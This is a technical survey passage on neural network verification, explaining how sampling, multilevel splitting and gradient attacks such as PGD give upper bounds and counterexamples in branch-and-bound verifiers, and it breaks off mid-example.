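# Upper bounds in neural network verification: sampling, gradient search and relaxation solutions as candidate counterexamples

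## What an upper bound is and when it matters

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, or finding an input in that set on which it fails. Ordinary testing can only do the second. Verifiers commonly treat the task as a minimisation problem. They compute a number from the network's output that is positive where the requirement holds and negative where it fails, then try to determine whether its smallest value over the set is positive or negative. They do this partly by proving that the number cannot fall below some level and partly by searching the set for inputs that make it small. Running the network on any allowed input gives an upper bound on the smallest value, because the smallest value can be no greater than the result. If that upper bound is negative, the network fails the requirement on that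 input, which completes the verification task.

### From a property to a minimum

A verification problem consists of a network, a set C of allowed inputs and a property of the output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five sensor readings that describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs either advice to turn or "clear of conflict". Here C consists of ranges of readings. The paper proves, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

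For an image classifier, the allowed set is usually a box around one picture. Each pixel value may change by at most ε, and the property is that the predicted label stays the same. The dimension of the box varies widely across benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists some whose networks have only two inputs and another in which 150,528 pixel values may vary at once.

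Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce all such properties to one form. Write N(x) for the output of the network on input x. If the property is a linear inequality c·N(x) > b, one extra linear layer computes

f(x) = c·N(x) − b,

which is positive exactly where the inequality holds. If several inequalities must all hold, f is the smallest of the corresponding differences. For a classifier, that means the smallest margin by which the correct label outscores a rival. If one inequality out of several suffices, f is the largest difference. Layers of standard kinds can compute these minima and maxima, so f is itself the output of a slightly larger network.

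This f is the verification objective, and its true minimum is f* = min f(x) over all x in C. When f* is positive the property holds everywhere and the instance is safe. When f* is negative the instance is unsafe, and any allowed input with f(x) < 0 is a counterexample. Competition reports label unsafe instances SAT and safe ones UNSAT, because they phrase the problem as a search for an input that satisfies the definition of a counterexample. (Authors differ on whether f* = 0 counts as safe.)

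### Bounds from above and below

By the definition of a minimum, f* ≤ f(x) for every allowed x. One run of the network therefore yields an upper bound, and it makes no difference how anyone chose the input: a guess is as valid as the result of an hour's optimisation. Only two conditions apply. The input must lie inside C, and f must come from the real network and not from an approximation of it. A lower bound ℓ is much harder to get, since it needs an argument that covers every allowed input at once. Together they enclose the minimum:

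ℓ ≤ f* ≤ f(x).

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives two stopping rules: a lower bound above 0 verifies the property, and an upper bound below 0 provides a counterexample. Otherwise, the question stays open. For example, finding f(x) = 0.3 at a million inputs doesn't rule out a negative value at another input, and a network can be safe even if the lower bound is −2.

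A lower bound can therefore never settle an unsafe instance, because that takes an input that violates the property. Counterexamples make up a large share of results in practice. In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances of the main track, 1,182 of them with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers checked these by running the submitted inputs through the network.

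### ReLUs and the triangle relaxation

f* is hard to compute because most networks that verifiers handle have ReLUs, or rectified linear units, between their linear layers. A ReLU takes a number z and outputs max(z, 0). If z is positive, it passes through unchanged and the ReLU is on, or active. If z is negative, the output is 0 and the ReLU is off, or inactive. Without ReLUs, f would be linear, and a linear program (the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities) could compute f* quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete with ReLUs.

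An activation pattern specifies which ReLUs are on and which are off. Within one pattern, every ReLU is either the identity or zero, so f is linear and a linear program can find its minimum over the inputs that produce the pattern. But there can be too many patterns to check them all. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, so each network has 2^300 conceivable patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

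The allowed set usually rules out most on/off patterns of the ReLUs. Starting from the input ranges, interval arithmetic computes a range [l, u] for the input z of each ReLU, one layer at a time. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off. A ReLU with l < 0 < u is called unstable because the computed range allows it to be either on or off. If the ranges are loose, some ReLUs count as unstable even though no allowed input switches them.

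For the unstable ones Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced a relaxation that the literature often calls the Planet relaxation, after the verifier built on it. It replaces the equation v = max(z, 0) by three inequalities:

- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In a plot of v against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU follows the two lower sides, and the third inequality gives the upper side. The slack is greatest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l). If every unstable ReLU is replaced by its triangle, minimising f becomes a linear program. The relaxed problem allows every combination of values the network can produce, along with many it cannot, so its minimum is a lower bound on f*.

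*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU with a given range, and that a family of fast verifiers can do no better than the linear program built from it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), which calls the triangle the Δ-relaxation, overcomes this limit with a tighter relaxation.

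Linear programs become slow as networks grow. Bunel and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds for each one on a network with 1,226 ReLUs and more than 2 seconds on one with 4,804, and a verifier may have to solve thousands. Bound propagation is the cheaper substitute. It keeps only two lines per unstable ReLU: the top of the triangle, and below it a line v ≥ αz with some slope α between 0 and 1. The backward form, which *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes, starts at the output. There f is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs. The method replaces each output by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative, so that the result can only err on the low side. That gives a linear bound in terms of the layer before. Repeating the step back to the input yields

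f(x) ≥ a·x + c for all x in C,

and on a box the minimum of the right-hand side is immediate: set each input to the bottom of its range where its coefficient is positive and to the top where it is negative. The best verifiers in the 2026 competition run this computation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search.

### A running example

Bunel and colleagues illustrate their methods on a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

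y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

The inputs range over the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], and the property is y > −5, so f = y + 5. For any input, one ReLU outputs |x₁ + x₂| and the other outputs 0, so the network computes y = −|x₁ + x₂|. This is highest along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0 and decreases on both sides. The minimum of y is −4, at the opposite corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so f* = 1 and the property holds.

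The example is small enough to do every bound by hand. Let s = x₁ + x₂, which ranges over [−4, 4], and call the two ReLU outputs a and b. Interval arithmetic places each of a and b between 0 and 4 and concludes only that y ≥ −8. This is too weak to prove y > −5, because it treats both ReLUs as if they could output 4 at once. The triangle's top side adds a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. Adding these two lines cancels s and leaves a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4. Bound propagation takes the same steps, since both outputs enter y with negative weight, and arrives at the same figure. (The published text gives −3 as the refined lower bound on y. That cannot be right for the printed equations, because y = −4 at the corner (2, 2).)

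Here the lower bound equals the true minimum, which is unusual. But the relaxed problem reaches −4 at every value of s, including s = 0, where the real network outputs 0. So a relaxation can give an exact lower bound and still return an input where the network's output is above the minimum.

Changing the property to y > −3 makes the instance unsafe, with f = y + 3 and f* = −1. The same relaxation gives a lower bound of ℓ = −1, and the input (0, 0) gives an upper bound of 3. Neither bound determines whether the property holds. Evaluating the network at (2, 2) gives f = −1, which proves that the property is violated.

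### The branch-and-bound loop

When the first bounds do not determine the sign of f*, complete verifiers divide the problem. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed that several earlier verifiers were versions of branch and bound, a standard global optimisation method. The 2020 paper restates the branch-and-bound loop as follows.

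1. Set the global upper bound to +∞ and the global lower bound to −∞, and put the whole problem on a list.
2. Continue as long as the global upper bound exceeds the global lower bound by more than a tolerance ε.
3. Take a subproblem from the list. The implementation by Bunel and colleagues takes the one with the smallest lower bound.
4. Split it, either by halving the range of one input or by taking an unstable ReLU and requiring it to be on in one part and off in the other.
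5. For each part, compute an upper bound: the value of f at some input in that part.
6. For the same part, compute a lower bound, usually from a relaxation.
7. If the new upper bound is smaller than the global one, it becomes the global one, and every subproblem on the list whose lower bound exceeds it goes.
8. Put the part on the list if its lower bound is below the global upper bound. Otherwise discard it.
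9. When all parts are done, set the global lower bound to the smallest lower bound on the list and return to step 2. At the end, return the global upper bound.

Many verifiers also bound the whole problem before the first split. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) does this and calls the smallest upper bound so far the incumbent.

Splitting improves the lower bounds because smaller parts have narrower ranges and fewer unstable ReLUs, and so smaller triangles. Step 5 produces the upper bound, which forms half of the stopping test in step 2 and is used in steps 7 and 8 to discard subproblems. The loop works with any method of choosing the input in step 5. Bunel and colleagues remark that heuristics suffice because any feasible point gives a valid upper bound, and their own variants either sampled inputs at random or evaluated the network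 at the solution of the relaxed problem.

When the problem is split on ReLUs, the input chosen for a part can lie outside that part. This happens if, for example, the part requires some ReLU to be on and the input turns it off. The input's value might not be an upper bound on the part's own minimum. It is still an upper bound on f*, because the input is allowed in the original problem, and if the input violates the property, it is still a valid counterexample.

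### The sign of the minimum, or the minimum itself

The loop as written finds f* to within ε, but most users of a verifier only want to know whether the property holds. The only change Bunel and colleagues make for them is to start the global upper bound at 0 instead of +∞. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) makes the same simplification. Step 8 then discards every part whose lower bound is above 0, since no counterexample can lie there, and the search stops as soon as any upper bound falls below 0.

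With this change, an upper bound helps only if it is negative, in which case it settles the verification question. A positive upper bound fails the test in step 7 and has no effect. Lowering it from 3 to 0.01 prunes no subproblems, because the threshold is already lower. If the goal is to find f* itself, each improvement in the upper bound lowers the threshold and may remove subproblems.

The running example shows both cases. Take f = y + 5 and cut the box into four quadrants at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. The quadrants that contain (2, 2) and (−2, −2) have lower bound 1. In the other two, s ranges only over [−2, 2], and the triangle gives a lower bound of 3. A verifier that wants f* and has tried only (0, 0), where f = 5, must keep all four quadrants. Once it tries (2, 2), where f = 1, it is finished, because no quadrant has a lower bound below 1. A verifier that wants only the yes or no can discard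 all four quadrants whichever inputs it has tried, because their lower bounds are all positive. With the unsafe property y > −3, the lower bounds become −1, −1, 1 and 1. The verifier can discard the two quadrants with lower bound 1 without an upper bound, but the other two remain until the search tries an input close enough to (2, 2) or (−2, −2) to violate the property.

For a yes/no question, all the time spent looking for counterexamples on a safe instance is therefore overhead, while on an unsafe one a good search can finish before the first split. Two common ways of grading a search method also suit different tasks, since the average distance between its upper bounds and f* matters for full minimisation, while how often it gets below zero matters for the yes/no question.

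A comparison by Bunel and colleagues on collision-avoidance properties gives some evidence that neglecting the search for counterexamples slows verifiers on unsafe instances. Planet, which doesn't test inputs along the way and reports a counterexample only when it has completed a whole activation pattern, solved none of the unsafe instances within two hours. The branch-and-bound variants, which did compute upper bounds, solved most of them very quickly. The programs also differed in other ways, including how often they rebuilt the relaxation and which linear programming solver they used, so the difference in speed is not due to the upper bounds alone.

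Minimising f can help even when only a yes or no answer is needed. Bunel and colleagues also tried an exact solver that encodes each ReLU with a 0/1 variable. When they set it to find any point with f ≤ 0, it tended to stop at exactly f = 0, and because of the large constants in the encoding, some of these points were not counterexamples in the real network. They got correct results on all 500 properties of one test set by having the solver minimise f and stopping it at the first negative value.

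Knowing f* itself, and not only its sign, is useful because a positive f* is the margin by which the property holds, and two safe networks can have very different margins. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for finding f* that stops when the upper and lower bounds are within ε of each other, or earlier if the user needs only the sign. On one hard image instance, where an exact solver took over 2,000 seconds, the verifier's upper bound was close to f* after a few rounds of splitting. Nearly all the later progress came from the lower bound, so a better search for inputs could have saved very little time after that point.

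Upper bounds also help show how loose a relaxation is. Salman and colleagues estimated the size of the smallest pixel change that alters an image's label. A relaxation gives a lower bound on that size by certifying that no smaller change alters the label, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps downhill on f and returns to the allowed set. Its upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds, and solving the best layer-by-layer relaxation exactly, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years, narrowed the gap only slightly. Such a gap could arise because the attack missed smaller changes that alter the label. But when they counted vulnerable images instead, the relaxation's results also fell well short of an exact solver's, so much of the looseness in that comparison came from the lower bounds.

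## Random sampling in the first branch-and-bound verifiers

The simplest way to carry out step 5 of the branch-and-bound loop is to draw random points from the current subproblem, run the network on them and keep the smallest value of f. Bunel and colleagues did this in the verifiers they built for *A Unified View* (NeurIPS 2018). Sampling only requires running the network. It often finds counterexamples for networks with five or six input variables, but it rarely gets close to the minimum for image classifiers, which have hundreds or thousands.

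### BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB

The paper's three variants all take upper bounds from random points and lower bounds from the Planet relaxation. After every split, they rebuild the relaxation by solving linear programs to narrow the range of each hidden neuron, then solve one more to get the lower bound. The variants differ in how they split.

- BaB halves the longest input range.
- BaBSB, where SB stands for smart branching, considers every input in turn. It computes a rough lower bound for each of the two halves, using one backward pass through the network, and notes the lower of the two. It then splits the input for which this figure is highest.
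- reluBaB splits on ReLUs. It takes the first unstable one in the earliest layer that has any.

On the collision-avoidance networks, the three variants averaged 1.7 to 2.1 seconds per subproblem. Running one of these networks once takes about 13,000 multiplications, which is well under a millisecond, so even thousands of samples per subproblem would add little time.

Bunel and colleagues tested the verifiers on 188 properties of these five-input networks, with a limit of two hours per property. BaBSB settled 98.40% of the properties within one hour. Reluplex, the best of the earlier verifiers, settled 79.26% within two hours, and BaBSB reached that percentage in about a hundredth of the time.

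The results don't show how much of this success came from sampling, because all three variants sample and the paper doesn't compare them with a version that gets its upper bounds another way. BaBSB and BaB differ only in which input they split, and this accounts for a large part of BaBSB's lead. On a subset of 20 properties, the better choice of splits reduced the number of subproblems about tenfold. The paper attributes reluBaB's lead over Planet to the rebuilt relaxation, although reluBaB also samples and Planet does not. In another experiment, every verifier slowed down as the number of inputs increased from 5 to 784, but this is not evidence about sampling because the property was true by a wide margin and there was no counterexample to find.

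### How far a random sample gets

A linear function is enough to show what happens to random samples as the number of inputs grows. Suppose that each of d inputs can vary by ε in either direction around a central value, and that f increases at the same rate w in every input. The minimum is at the corner where every input is at the bottom of its range, and f is lower there than at the centre by wεd. For any point in the box, let t be the share of this drop that the point achieves, so that t = 0 at the centre and t = 1 at the minimum. If u_i is the distance that input i has moved towards the bottom of its range, on a scale from −1 to 1, then

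t = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_d)/d.

Under uniform sampling each u_i has mean 0 and variance 1/3. Their average t therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(3d). In a typical sample, the inputs that moved the right way and those that moved the wrong way almost cancel. When d is large, t is close to normally distributed, and the highest of N normal draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. So the best of N samples reaches

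t ≈ √(2 ln N / (3d)).

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. A million samples get 11% of the way from the centre to the minimum. (The formula slightly overestimates this distance, and the exact average is closer to 10%.) For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and a million samples get 5.5% of the way. Drawing more samples barely helps, because the distance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N. Doubling it requires raising N to the fourth power, from a million samples to 10^24.

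Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its mean, and it doesn't rely on the normal approximation. It implies that a single sample gets at least halfway with probability at most exp(−d/8), or about 3 × 10^−43 for d = 784. The actual probability is around 10^−141.

With five inputs, however, a million samples will usually include several that get at least 90% of the way to the minimum. A sample gets that far if its five distances from the bottom of each input's range, measured as fractions of the full range, add up to no more than 0.25. The share of the box where this holds is 0.25^5/5!, or about 8 in a million.

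Sampling only the corners of the box works better because every input then moves as far as it can, though still in a random direction. The variance of u_i rises from 1/3 to 1, and the best of a million corners gets 19% of the way to the minimum on MNIST. The gradient at the centre gives the direction that lowers f for each input, so a single gradient-sign step, which moves each input to the end of its range in that direction, reaches the minimum exactly. The table gives the share of the drop that each method achieves.

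| Method | d = 5 | d = 784 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million uniform samples | 93% | 11% | 5.5% |
| A million random corners | 100% | 19% | 9.5% |
| One gradient-sign step | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random sampling therefore misses all but the most blatant violations. Because the total drop grows in proportion to ε, a million samples are likely to find a counterexample only when the box is about nine times as wide on MNIST, or about eighteen times as wide on CIFAR-10, as the smallest box that contains one. Research on actual classifiers supports this. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, cite theoretical and experimental work by Franceschi and colleagues, who found that random noise must be larger than an attacker's perturbation by a factor of order √d to change a label.

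Equal weights are the worst case for sampling. If f depends on only k of the inputs, and equally on each, then k replaces d in the formula, and sampling can succeed on a large image whose label depends on a few pixels. Real networks are also nonlinear, so one gradient step may stop short of the minimum or move in the wrong direction, which is why attacks such as PGD take many steps.

### What splitting does to the sampled region

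Halving an input range shrinks the box from which the verifier samples. In the running example with the unsafe property y > −3, the counterexamples are the inputs where x₁ + x₂ is above 3 or below −3. They fill two triangles at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with a total area of 1 in a box of area 16. One uniform sample finds a counterexample with probability 1/16, and 50 samples find at least one with probability 96%. If the verifier cuts the box into quadrants, it can discard two using their lower bounds. In each of the other two, a sample succeeds with probability 1/8.

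This gain also shrinks as the number of inputs grows. In the linear example, halving one range and keeping the better half moves the centre of the box 1/(2d) of the way to the minimum. Moving the centre halfway therefore takes five splits with five inputs and 784 splits with 784 inputs, even if the lower bounds direct the verifier to the better half every time. Halving every range produces 32 boxes with five inputs and 2^784 with 784, so a verifier with loose bounds could spend its whole time limit on the wrong boxes. Bunel and colleagues add that the computation needed to choose a split in BaBSB grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

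A ReLU split does not change the input ranges. Fixing a first-layer ReLU as on or off cuts the input box along a hyperplane. For deeper ReLUs, the boundary bends wherever an earlier ReLU switches, and the region can break into separate pieces. There is no simple way to sample uniformly from such a region. The verifier can draw points from the whole box and reject those that violate the conditions, but if each split halves the remaining volume, only about one point in a billion satisfies all the conditions after 30 splits. Some combinations of conditions contradict one another and leave the region empty, so if every sample is rejected, the verifier cannot tell whether the region is empty or just small.

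A verifier can also ignore the conditions and test points from anywhere in the box. These points still give valid upper bounds on f*, but they come from the same distribution for every subproblem, so splitting no longer concentrates them. Sampling only points that satisfy the conditions doesn't always help either. In the running example, requiring the first ReLU to be on leaves the half of the box where x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. That half contains one of the two triangles, so the chance of success per sample is still 1/16.

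For image networks, Bunel and colleagues switched in 2020 to variants that split on ReLUs and evaluate the network at the relaxation solution. A later verifier from the same group, *oval bab*, gets its upper bounds from a gradient attack.

### Moving samples towards the violation in stages

If a fraction p of the allowed inputs violates the property, the chance that N independent samples contain no counterexample is about exp(−Np). Finding one counterexample therefore takes about 1/p samples, and estimating p takes more. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on engineering reliability, estimating a probability of 10^−r to within 10% takes about 10^(r+2) samples.

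Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce the computation this takes with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. They wanted to measure how often a network fails under random inputs as well as whether it can fail, and the method also produces counterexamples. "Splitting" here means copying promising samples, not dividing the problem as in branch and bound.

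Reaching f ≤ 0 in one draw may be nearly impossible, but the tenth of the samples with the lowest values of f can always serve as the starting point for the next set. Suppose L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0 are levels of f. The probability that a random input has f ≤ 0 equals the probability of f ≤ L₁, times the probability of f ≤ L₂ given f ≤ L₁, and so on down to 0. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of samples. The algorithm below uses the same sign convention for f.

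1. Draw N inputs from the allowed set. Webb and colleagues mostly used N = 10,000.
2. Run the network on all of them and set the level L to the value of f that the lowest tenth reach. If this value is negative, set L to 0.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of samples with f ≤ L. The share is about a tenth in every round except possibly the last.
4. If the running estimate has fallen below a preset threshold P_min, stop and return 0.
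5. If L is 0, stop and return the running estimate. The samples at or below L violate the property.
6. Otherwise discard the samples above L and replace the whole set with N random copies of the survivors.
7. Move each copy by M small random steps. A step that would leave the allowed set or raise f above L does not count, and the copy stays where it was. Then return to step 2.

Step 7 uses the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard way to sample from a region by making random moves through it. Without this step, the set would soon consist of duplicates of a few points. The algorithm adjusts the size of the moves as it runs so that about 23% of them are accepted.

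When violations are rare, this method needs far fewer runs of the network than plain sampling. A probability of 10^−9 takes nine rounds. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per round, this takes about 10^8 runs, compared with 10^11 for a plain estimate accurate to within 10%. Engineers use a closely related method, subset simulation, to estimate how often structures fail. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) likewise describes it as a sequence of nested and more frequent events. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) lists several newer methods that also use intermediate thresholds to move samples gradually towards failures.

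Webb and colleagues first tested multilevel splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network comes with 500 properties, of which 172 are false. They compared the algorithm with plain uniform sampling, using 10^10 samples per property. Both methods returned zero for all 328 true properties. Multilevel splitting found counterexamples to all 172 false properties, while plain sampling found none for 8 of them. A typical run took about 3 seconds with multilevel splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.

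So even with six inputs, ten billion random samples can fail to find a counterexample. But these properties are unusually hard for a sampler. Ehlers obtained them by searching for the box size at which the network's prediction begins to change, so some of the boxes barely contain a counterexample. The same properties are easy for complete verifiers. In the comparison by Bunel and colleagues, most verifiers settled all 500 in about ten seconds, proving the true ones as well as finding counterexamples to the false ones.

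Multilevel splitting has an advantage over complete verifiers on larger networks, since it only has to run the network and works with any architecture. Webb and colleagues applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. Its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure. Each plain sampling estimate used 5 × 10^9 samples and took about twenty minutes, while multilevel splitting took a few minutes. The CIFAR-10 classifier, which has four times as many inputs as the MNIST one, needed more random steps per round for similar accuracy. On a network with about two million parameters, multilevel splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with an hour for plain sampling.

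### Why an estimate of zero proves nothing

A positive estimate from this algorithm comes with inputs that violate the property, which anyone can check by running the network. An estimate of zero means only that the running estimate fell below P_min before the level reached 0. The algorithm needs this threshold because on a safe instance the level would never reach 0 and it would run forever. It also returns zero on an unsafe instance where violations are rarer than P_min.

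Webb and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples may occupy a region with probability below P_min, or even a region with no volume. For a ReLU network on a box, the second case arises only when f touches 0 without going below it. The network is continuous, so any input with f < 0 has neighbours in the box where f is also negative. A true probability of zero would therefore rule out counterexamples with f < 0, but no finite number of samples can establish that the probability is zero.

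Lowering the threshold doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment on MNIST, Webb and colleagues set P_min to exp(−250), about 10^−109, but in the linear example with 784 inputs the chance of getting halfway to the minimum is even smaller, about 10^−141. If f becomes negative only beyond the halfway point, the algorithm should return zero, although one gradient-sign step finds a counterexample. Webb and colleagues therefore treat the share of images with an estimate of zero as an upper bound on the share that is safe, and compare it with a lower bound, the share that a relaxation proves safe.

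*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned the estimate into a test with a stated error rate. The user chooses a critical probability, and the network passes if violations appear rarer than that. The algorithm can work with as few as two samples. In each round, it discards the one with the higher f and replaces it with a randomly moved copy of the other. The number of rounds is set so that a network with violations more common than the critical probability rarely passes. The amount of computation grows with the logarithm of one over the critical probability, so very small values are practical.

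The test was tried on 225 cases from the collision-avoidance networks, with a critical probability of 10^−50, and the results were compared with those of a complete verifier. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but also 9 of the 112 that it had found unsafe. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions.

The paper's explanation is that the critical probability was still too high. This is hard to believe with five inputs, because a cube that fills 10^−50 of the box has sides 10^−10 times as long as the box's, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can usually distinguish. The stated error rate assumes that each replacement is an independent draw from the region below the current level, but a copy moved by 40 random steps only approximates one. Both samples may have repeatedly ended up in a part of the box where f has a low point but no counterexample. If so,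 a smaller critical probability would not have fixed the problem.

On MNIST, with a critical probability of 10^−35, the test passed 85% of images when pixels could vary by 0.1, while an incomplete verifier proved only 22% safe. Many of the remaining images could be safe, because the verifier's bounds are loose, but passing the test is weak evidence of this. In the linear example with 784 inputs, the probability of a violation is below 10^−35 when the nearest counterexamples are more than about a quarter of the way to the minimum. Tit and colleagues meant the test for random noise, where an event this rare can be ignored, but a verifier has to rule out every counterexample, however unlikely it is to occur by chance.

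### Sampled ranges and gradient-guided samples

Random samples have since been used to compute lower bounds too. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) runs the network on random inputs and records the range of values that each neuron takes. These ranges are narrower than those from interval arithmetic or bound propagation, so they give a tighter relaxation. But they can be too narrow, since the lowest value in a sample is an upper bound on the neuron's true minimum. The resulting lower bound on f* therefore holds only with some probability. An older statistical result by Wilks limits the share of inputs that give values outside a sampled range, but not how far outside those values fall. The paper adds bounds on that distance, which can be large in high dimensions. For a neuron that behaves like the linear example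 on MNIST, a million samples leave 89% of the way to the minimum unexplored.

Both groups that worked on multilevel splitting suggested using gradients to speed it up, and Tit and colleagues did so in their 2023 paper. They replaced the random steps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each sample momentum and uses the gradient as a force on it. On an MNIST network, 10 such moves per round gave the same average estimate as at least 500 random steps in the version by Webb and colleagues, and the estimates varied much less between runs.

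The difference was greatest on ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The version by Webb and colleagues estimated the probability of a violation as zero, even with many samples and many steps per round. The gradient-guided versions returned positive estimates for the same image and noise range.

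## Gradient attacks from random starting points

A gradient attack chooses only its starting point at random. It then moves the input in a direction that lowers f, and every point on the way is a candidate counterexample. The direction comes from the gradient of f, which lists the rate at which f changes with each coordinate of the input. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates, however many coordinates there are, and takes about as long as running the network once or twice.

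### Projected gradient descent on a box

The usual gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it to attack image classifiers and to train classifiers that resist attack. To search a box, PGD needs a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of runs R.

1. Draw a starting point x at random from the box.
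2. Run the network on x. If f(x) < 0, stop, because x is a counterexample.
3. Compute the gradient of f at x with a backward pass.
4. Lower each input by α if its component of the gradient is positive, and raise it by α if the component is negative.
5. Clip the result: if an input has left its range, put it back at the nearest end.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 up to T times. Then start again from step 1, for up to R runs in all.

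In one line, steps 3 to 5 are

x ← clip(x − α·sign(∇f(x))).

The step uses only the signs of the gradient, so every input moves by the same amount, however weakly it affects f. This suits a box because a linear f has its minimum over the box at a corner, and inputs with small weights have to move as far as the others to reach it. With a fixed step size, the search can jump back and forth across a low point, so the verifier should use the lowest value of f found during the search as its upper bound, since the last value may be higher.

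Attacks on classifiers often use a training loss in place of f, but a verifier can minimize f directly. When f is the smallest of several margins, one for each wrong label, its gradient depends only on the margin that is smallest at the current point. Some attacks therefore run once for each wrong label.

PGD developed from simpler methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of length ε from the original image, and I-FGSM takes many smaller steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as I-FGSM with clipping and a random start. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked four large image classifiers. FGSM succeeded on 55% to 73% of images, and I-FGSM on at least 98.6%.

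Their own method, MI-FGSM, adds momentum by stepping along the sign of a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same size. The momentum is meant to carry the search past small humps and poor local optima. On the network under attack, MI-FGSM did no better than I-FGSM, which had almost no room for improvement. When they tried the altered images on other networks, momentum often doubled the success rate. A verifier always has the network itself, so these results don't show whether momentum helps it find rare counterexamples.

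Another refinement changes the starting points. Before the attack begins, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, pick a random direction in the network's output space and take two gradient steps that move the output in that direction.

### A start on the wrong side

PGD can fail on the running example, y = −|x₁ + x₂| with the property y > −3, when the box is reduced to [−2, 1] × [−2, 1]. Then f = 3 − |s|, where s = x₁ + x₂ ranges from −4 to 2. The minimum is f* = −1 at (−2, −2), and the counterexamples fill the small triangle at that corner where s < −3. PGD can get stuck at the opposite corner, (1, 1), which is a local minimum with y = −2 and f = 1.

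The outcome depends on the initial sign of s. If s is negative, the gradient of f is (1, 1), and PGD lowers both inputs until it reaches a counterexample. With α = 0.5, a run from (−0.5, 0.1) goes through (−1, −0.4) and (−1.5, −0.9) to (−2, −1.4), where f = −0.4. If s is positive, the gradient is (−1, −1), and PGD raises both inputs. A run from (0.5, 0.1) goes through (1, 0.6) to (1, 1) and stays there. Momentum would not help, because every step is already toward that corner.

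The starting points with s > 0 fill a triangle of area 2 in a box of area 9, so a single run fails with probability 2/9. Ten independent runs all fail with probability (2/9)^10, or about 3 × 10^−7. With α = 0.5 no run needs more than five steps, so ten runs take about as much computation as 100 plain evaluations of the network. A random sample finds a counterexample with probability 1/18, so 100 samples all miss with probability 0.3%.

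PGD can also get stuck on the line s = 0, where f is at its highest. Both ReLUs have input 0 there, and a ReLU has no well-defined slope at 0. According to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021), PyTorch and TensorFlow set this slope to 0. The gradient is then zero, so PGD doesn't move. Any other slope gives the same result in this network, because the contributions of the two ReLUs cancel. A random start almost never falls exactly on the line, but the centre of the original box, [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], lies on it. An attack that started there would stay at f = 3, although on that box a run from any point off the line reaches a counterexample.

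### When more restarts stop helping

If a share p of the starting points leads to a counterexample, R runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^R. In the example p is 7/9, but in a network with many inputs it can be too small for any number of restarts. Let s be the sum of d inputs, each between −2 and 1, and let

y = −5·ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s),

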